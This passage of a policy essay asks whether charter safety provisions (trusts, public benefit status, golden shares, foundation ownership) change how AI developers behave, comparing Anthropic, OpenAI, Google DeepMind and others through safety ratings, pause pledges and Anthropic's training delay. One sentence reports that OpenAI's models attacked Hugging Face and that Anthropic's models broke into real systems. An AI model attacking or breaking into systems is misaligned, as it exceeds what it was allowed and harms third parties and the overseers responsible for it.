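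Foundations have also tried to give up control of companies. In 2002 the trust that controls Hershey, the chocolate maker, put the company up for sale to diversify the investments that fund its school for poor children. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to block the sale, and the trustees then voted ten to seven to abandon it. Klick and Sitkoff (2008) estimated that preventing the sale cost Hershey's stockholders about $2.7 billion. The state's main concern was local jobs, although the trust's purpose was to run a school. An attorney general can therefore stop trustees from giving up control, but may do so for political reasons.

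### Public benefit corporations on the stock market

Public benefit corporations (PBCs) have a shorter record, but investors do not seem to avoid them. Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021) found that nearly 300 PBCs together raised more than $2.5 billion in venture capital between 2013 and 2019. Veeva, a publicly listed software company, became a PBC in 2021 with the support of about 99% of the votes cast.

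Investors' enthusiasm for public benefit corporations (PBCs) may mean that they expect the status to change very little. Fisch and Solomon (2021) read the purpose statements of the most economically significant PBCs and found that most were too vague and aspirational to have legal force. Murray (2015) checked an early group of benefit corporations and found that fewer than one in ten had published the report their states' laws required. Most of these were small private companies. Listed companies may comply more often because they have more lawyers and more people watching them.

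Danone, a French food company, offers the clearest test of a listed company's mission. In June 2020, its stockholders voted, with more than 99% of votes in favor, to make it an *entreprise à mission*, a French legal status for companies with social or environmental goals. Nine months later, after activist investors complained about weak results, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had championed the change. Danone kept its mission, but the mission did not protect Faber, because ordinary stockholders still elected the directors.

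There is no comprehensive count of listed PBCs that have given up the status. xAI gave it up while it was private. In a related case, the online marketplace Etsy listed in 2015 with a private certificate for socially responsible companies. The issuer later required Etsy to become a benefit corporation to keep it. Etsy let the certificate lapse in 2017, after activist investors had pressed it to cut costs and a new chief executive had taken over. Some PBCs disappear for ordinary business reasons. AppHarvest, a listed PBC that grew vegetables in greenhouses, went bankrupt in 2023.

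This record contains no evidence that the PBC form ruins companies or that it reliably restrains them. To measure its effect, a researcher would need to find decisions that cost a PBC's stockholders money and show that a similar ordinary company decided differently.

### Shares held by governments

A "golden share" lets a government veto certain company decisions without owning most of the company. The United States obtained one in 2025, when it allowed Nippon Steel of Japan to buy U.S. Steel. U.S. Steel needs the government's consent to move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, cut promised investments, transfer jobs abroad, or close or idle plants before agreed dates. While Donald Trump is president, he decides whether to consent. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* (2025) criticized the deal for giving him this power personally.

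The first reported test of the golden share came within three months. U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but keep paying the roughly 800 workers there, so it could have argued that this did not count as a closure. According to the Wall Street Journal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the chief executive that the government would use its golden share to block the plan. U.S. Steel reversed the decision in September 2025, without a formal veto from the government.

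This is the most effective use of a special share among these cases. The government learned of the decision before the company carried it out, could cite a specific restriction, and had many other ways to hurt the company if it resisted. But the restriction protected jobs in a politically important industry, and the person who enforced it would get credit from voters.

The power to overrule management brings a government political problems, and workers and voters may also hold it responsible for what management does. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026) describes how the golden share agreement complicated contract negotiations with the steelworkers' union, both for U.S. Steel and for its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs. Noah's *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections* (2026) argues that the share put Trump in a difficult position.

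Governments may not need a special share to influence a company. *지분 확보에 경영 개입까지...美서 '트럼프식 국가자본주의' 비판 확산* (정, 2026), an article on the Trump administration's growing role in private companies, reports that Trump openly said he had a hand in Jensen Huang's return as chief executive of Nvidia. It also cites a warning from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, that a government with a stake can push a company into decisions that hurt its stockholders in the long run.

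China's government takes small company stakes that come with board seats. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and named one of its three directors. ByteDance owns TikTok and develops the Doubao AI models. State-backed investors have taken similar stakes in units of Weibo and Alibaba. The best-known stake in Alibaba is in a media business, not the unit that builds its Qwen AI models.

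Press accounts link these stakes mainly to control of online content. No state-appointed director is publicly known to have voted down a management decision, which may mean that managers avoid proposing anything the state would oppose. Regulators are also powerful enough to impose their decisions without a director. In 2020 they halted the stock-market listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days before trading was due to begin.

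A golden share in an AI developer could in principle let a government stop a dangerous release. But the government might also want powerful models quickly for its military, or want a domestic company to stay ahead of foreign rivals. It could then use the share to overrule a cautious board.

### What the stronger provisions had in common

| Provision | Clear trigger? | Does the holder have its own money and staff? | How can the holder enforce it? | What happened |
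|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's board | For board seats, but not for the social mission | No | By suing, but only over some terms | Worked for two decades, then lost most of its court claims |
| Reuters Founders Share | Yes, percentages of ownership | Little | By outvoting everyone else | The trustees waived the limit in return for new promises |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | None needed | Yes | By electing the board | Replaced most of the independent directors |
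| Danone's mission | No | No holder | Not applicable | Did not protect the chief executive |
| U.S. Steel golden share | Yes, a list of decisions | Yes | By refusing consent | Management reversed its plan |

Five well-known cases cannot prove which features matter, especially since the holders that did best were also rich or powerful in other ways. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a company cannot easily claim that a rule does not apply when the rule names an event, such as closing a plant or passing 15% ownership. By contrast, the West Bank decision could count as either social mission or business operations, and Unilever chose the reading that suited it. OpenAI's phrase "safety and security issues" is similarly open to argument.

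A foundation or trust with power over a company can survive a dispute with it if it has its own money. Magnum could cut off the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's funding and take back its office, whereas the Novo Nordisk Foundation has its own investments and employees. The OpenAI Foundation is rich, but most of its wealth is in OpenAI stock. Anthropic's trustees would have to ask the company for resources even during a dispute with it.

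Votes have made more difference than a right to sue. The Danish foundations and the Reuters trustees could use their votes without persuading a judge. The Ben & Jerry's directors had to go to court, and they learned after 26 years that the agreement did not let them bring most of their claims. Lawsuits are more useful as a backup, to make a company count the votes properly or to stop trustees from giving their power away, as in the Hershey case.

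None of these features determines what the holder will want. The Reuters trustees had the votes to enforce their limit but chose to waive it. Novo Nordisk's foundation used its votes to pursue growth.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The most important difference between foundation-owned companies and AI developers is their need for capital. Foundation-owned companies usually grow by reinvesting their profits and borrow cautiously, which is partly why their owners can be patient. AI developers cannot wait for profits to fund their growth. Anthropic's revenue, for example, covers only a small fraction of what it has committed to spend on computing.

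The Carlsberg Foundation's charter used to require it to own at least 51% of the stock of Carlsberg, the brewer. In 2007, when the company needed a lot of money for an acquisition, the foundation changed the minimum to 25% of the stock and 51% of the votes so that Carlsberg could issue new shares. The next year Carlsberg raised about 30 billion kroner, then around $6 billion, and joined Heineken in buying Scottish & Newcastle, a British brewer.

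Extra votes let a foundation keep its majority while the company issues many new shares. If Novo Nordisk's foundation has 77% of the votes, counting the few B shares it owns, the company could issue about 1.7 new B shares for every existing share before the foundation lost its majority. Dilution is even less of a threat to the special shares at OpenAI and Anthropic, but investors can still make their money conditional on a change of structure, as OpenAI's did in 2024. A foundation seldom faces such conditions if its company can fund itself.

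The danger is also harder to see with AI. Anyone can tell whether a steel plant is open or whether a bidder owns 15% of a company, but the holder needs technical tests to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, and the company usually runs them. The trigger could instead be something easier to observe, such as the amount of computing power used in training or the absence of an outside evaluator's approval, but these only roughly track the danger.

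Courts also move too slowly. The Ben & Jerry's dispute over the West Bank began in 2021, and related claims were still before a judge more than five years later. An AI developer may release several generations of models in that time. A later owner could restore Ben & Jerry's social mission if it were lost, but a court cannot recall a model after its weights have been published, or undo a disaster the model has caused.

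## Do AI developers with these provisions behave differently from those without?

Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest safety provisions in their charters and the best safety ratings. But the people who wrote those provisions already cared about safety, so the ratings are weak evidence of whether the provisions work. Both companies have weakened promises to pause development, as have Google DeepMind and Meta.

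Some developers lack such provisions because the people who wanted them could not get them. At Google, for example, a subsidiary's founders and a group of outside stockholders each asked for stronger oversight, and neither got it.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent of Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014 and covered its large losses. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more independence, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021.

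DeepMind's founders suggested several arrangements, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). A partial spin-out would have made DeepMind a separate company in which Google kept a stake, so its independence would have depended on who held the votes. A nonprofit structure would have gone further. British nonprofits are often companies limited by guarantee, which have members but no shares. If DeepMind had become one, Google would have had no stock to give it a claim on profits. The founders reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching, according to a copy of a Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev.

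Google ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead. Such a board can give advice, but its members would risk their careers by blocking a project that Google's leaders wanted.

The main problem for DeepMind's founders was that they had already sold the company to Google, so they could only try to persuade Google or leave. Anthropic's founders wrote their oversight body into investment documents in 2021, when investors who disliked the idea could decline to invest.

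### What Alphabet's stockholders asked for

Outside stockholders asked for much less. In 2026, SHARE, a Canadian group that promotes responsible investment, joined two investment firms in proposing that the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, add AI to the written mandate of its audit committee (SHARE, 2026). They complained that the board had "eliminated clear accountability" for the technology's risks. PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* quotes the proposal, which "requests" formal oversight of AI development and of risks to users' human rights.

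The board could have ignored this request even if a majority had supported it. If the board had agreed, the committee would have been required to discuss AI but would have gained no new power to stop a model.

The proposal got 3.73% of the vote in June. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by the data company sec-api.io, estimates how much the founders' shares affected the result. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold 52.7% of Alphabet's votes, mostly through Class B shares with ten votes each. If every Class B share voted with the board, support among the other stockholders was:

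461 million / (12,370 million − 8,358 million) ≈ 11.5%

The same method gives these results for other proposals on the ballot:

| Proposal | Official support | Estimated support without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Add AI to the audit committee's mandate | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.21% | 37.6% |
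| Give every share one vote | 31.10% | 95.9% |

The founders had enough votes to defeat all four proposals. Even if every other stockholder who voted had backed the committee proposal, it would have received only about 32% of the vote. But the founders' voting power does not explain why so few outside stockholders supported it. Nearly all of them voted for equal voting rights, which also had no chance of passing, so they were willing to back a losing proposal they liked.

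Alphabet's board replied that it already had technical expertise and had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. That committee met once in 2025. The analysis's claim that the stockholders' proposal prompted the company to act before the vote is doubtful, because the committee was eight months old by the time of the vote and the 2025 ballot had no such proposal.

Investors still file many proposals on social issues at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, though Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* found that the number fell between 2024 and 2026. A company whose founders hold most of the votes is unlikely to adopt a strong safety provision unless the founders want one. Companies with provisions therefore also tend to have founders who worry about safety, which makes it hard to compare them fairly with companies without provisions.

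### How outsiders rate the companies

The newest broad comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine developers up to June 3, 2026, and seven outside experts used it to grade them. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Each developer's overall score is the average of its six area scores, on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

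| Developer | Safety body with power over the board or releases? | Overall score | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, the Trust | 2.66 (C+) | B |
| OpenAI | Yes, the Foundation and its safety committee | 2.28 (C) | C |
| Google DeepMind | No | 2.01 (C) | C- |
| Meta | No | 1.32 (D+) | D+ |
| Z.ai | None known | 0.88 (D-) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | None known | 0.87 (D-) | D- |
| xAI | No | 0.65 (F) | F |
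| DeepSeek | None known | 0.47 (F) | F |
| Mistral | None known | 0.33 (F) | F |

If the order were random, the two developers with safety bodies would have a 1 in 36 chance of taking the top two places. Luck is an unlikely explanation, but the companies differ in many other ways that could also explain the ranking. Founder control by itself does not seem to help, since the founder-controlled developers (Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and xAI) have scores ranging from 2.66 to 0.65.

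The comparison is also partly circular, because one of the four governance indicators, "Company Structure & Mandate", measures whether a company has enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore earn credit for having provisions, whether or not those provisions have any effect.

Company structure probably has little effect on the overall score. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each area equally, structure would make up 1/24 of the total, and going from the worst possible grade to the best would add 4.3 / 24, or about 0.18 points. Anthropic leads Google DeepMind by 0.65 points, so structure alone can't explain its lead. OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by only 0.27 points, and structure could account for most of that. The true effect could be larger or smaller, because reviewers chose their own weights.

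Three of the four indicators behind the governance grades concern whistleblowing rather than charters, so Anthropic's B does not mean that reviewers thought its Trust worked well.

Disclosure affects the scores too. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public documents and acknowledges that it often can't tell poor safety practice from poor transparency. One of its indicators is whether a company answers the institute's survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

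The evidence predates July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic reported that its own models had broken into real systems. OpenAI's score therefore does not reflect its most serious known safety failure.

An earlier rating by the research group SaferAI covers only what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve published safety policies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best company on each criterion would have scored 54%.

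Governance is also one of the four parts of this score, but the governance criteria mostly concern ordinary management, such as internal audits and who makes decisions. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, Microsoft scored 25%, and the median was zero. Microsoft could appoint such an executive without changing its charter. Stelling and colleagues also warn that written commitments may not match what companies do.

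The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI both rate Anthropic first, but their ratings are not independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own grades on safety policies.

Neither rating provides much information about small public benefit corporations. The institute chooses companies mainly by how capable their models are, which leaves out most small laboratories.

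### Promises, contracts and forced pauses

The two groups look more alike in their decisions than in their documents, and decisions are better evidence. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, which reviewers called a "moving goalpost".

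Anthropic and OpenAI could easily change their pledges because they had made them only in published policies. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have replaced directors who accepted the change, and OpenAI's safety committee could have demanded stricter rules. There is no public sign that either body tried.

Companies with and without provisions also changed their policies on military work in the same direction. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, and all had reversed those bans by 2026. But Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon in February 2026. Anthropic's refusal is fairly good evidence of restraint because it cost the company money, but it is poor evidence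 that charter provisions led to that restraint, since OpenAI had them too.

Public support for a slowdown also does not distinguish companies with these provisions from those without them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably (Karpf 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), as did the head of Google DeepMind (Parekh 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Musk's xAI had given up its public benefit status two years earlier. Agreeing with an essay does not commit a company to anything, which may be why leaders of such different companies could all do it.

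The US government imposed a firmer pause than any of these companies had promised. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. Parekh reports that the government kept Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. Neither company's charter affected these actions, and a government could do the same to Google or Meta.

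### Who decided to delay Anthropic's training run?

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the learned settings a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment. The delay could last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied by January.

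*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

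The announcement does not make clear who decided on the delay. Amodei introduces the decision with "We recently decided", in the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral". There is no public sign that the Trust asked for the delay or that the board voted on it. Management can normally decide when to train a model, so neither the Trust nor the board had to be involved.

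The provisions may still have helped indirectly. Amodei knew that investors could not vote him off the board over a delay and directors chosen by the Trust might object if he took too little care. But he had worked on AI risk since 2016, years before Anthropic existed, and might have made the same decision at an ordinary company he controlled.

He argues that Anthropic improves the industry because responsible practices attract good employees, and rivals copy those practices to compete for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. His explanation does not depend on Anthropic's charter.

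Anthropic was also under public pressure. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of its listing, and several well-known safety researchers had broken with the company. A delay might have helped Anthropic keep worried employees, regardless of its charter.

Investors did not test the provisions this time. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though other news may have contributed, including rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. If investors were content with the delay, directors did not need legal protection from them.

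People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It would be about half of a three-month lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the research group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but says it doesn't go far enough. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China.

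The 14-day wait is easier to judge, because Amodei himself suggested that the law might require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying out less than a quarter of that. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if AI began to improve itself and six more generations of Claude followed, the waits would add up to 84 days, which he finds hopelessly inadequate.

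Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company, and sometimes does not. That pattern fits a company whose leaders decide case by case better than one required to act by its charter.

OpenAI's record is different in one respect, since its safety committee has formally asked for two delays.

### How to tell the clause from the people

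Comparing Google DeepMind with OpenAI roughly controls for the leaders' concerns, because the founders of both feared that powerful AI could end up under the wrong control. DeepMind's founders failed to get the provision they wanted, yet their laboratory now scores only slightly below OpenAI. This suggests that a provision adds little to what concerned leaders would do anyway. But Google is far richer than OpenAI was and has less need to please new investors, so DeepMind might have done worse without Google as its parent.

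Another approach is to follow one company as its provisions change. The institute's grade for OpenAI fell from C+ in its winter 2025 edition to C in the summer of 2026, after the restructuring. xAI ranked fourth in the winter edition, more than a year after it lost its public benefit status, and then fell to seventh. Neither change is strong evidence about the effect of charters, because the institute had added two indicators on harms and military use, and xAI had stopped answering its survey.

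Over the same period, the law changed for developers both with and without these provisions. California, New York and Illinois passed AI safety laws, and European rules took effect. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own safety policy can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A company without a charter provision therefore has more reason than before to keep its promises, which narrows the difference between the two groups.

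Researchers could allow for this by comparing changes across companies. Suppose a developer gives an outside committee the power to approve releases, and the average time between finishing a model and releasing it rises from 30 days to 50. If the average at similar developers without a committee rises from 30 days to 45 over the same period, new laws or public pressure probably explain 15 of the 20 extra days, and the committee might explain the other five.

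Comparing developers that have these provisions with those that don't would need more companies than exist today and more information than they publish. As law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed".

Companies could help answer this question sooner by recording, with dates, when management wanted to release each major model, what the safety body required, and when the release took place. They could publish the record a year later, with sensitive details removed. A delay that management had opposed would be strong evidence that the provision mattered. OpenAI's committee chair has testified that he met no pushback, so the two delays he described do not provide this evidence.

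A change of leadership would reveal even more. If most of Anthropic's founders left and their successors cared less about safety, the Trust would have to hold the company to its mission without the founders' help. Researchers could then see whether the Trust replaced directors who approved risky releases, and whether the company became more careful afterwards.
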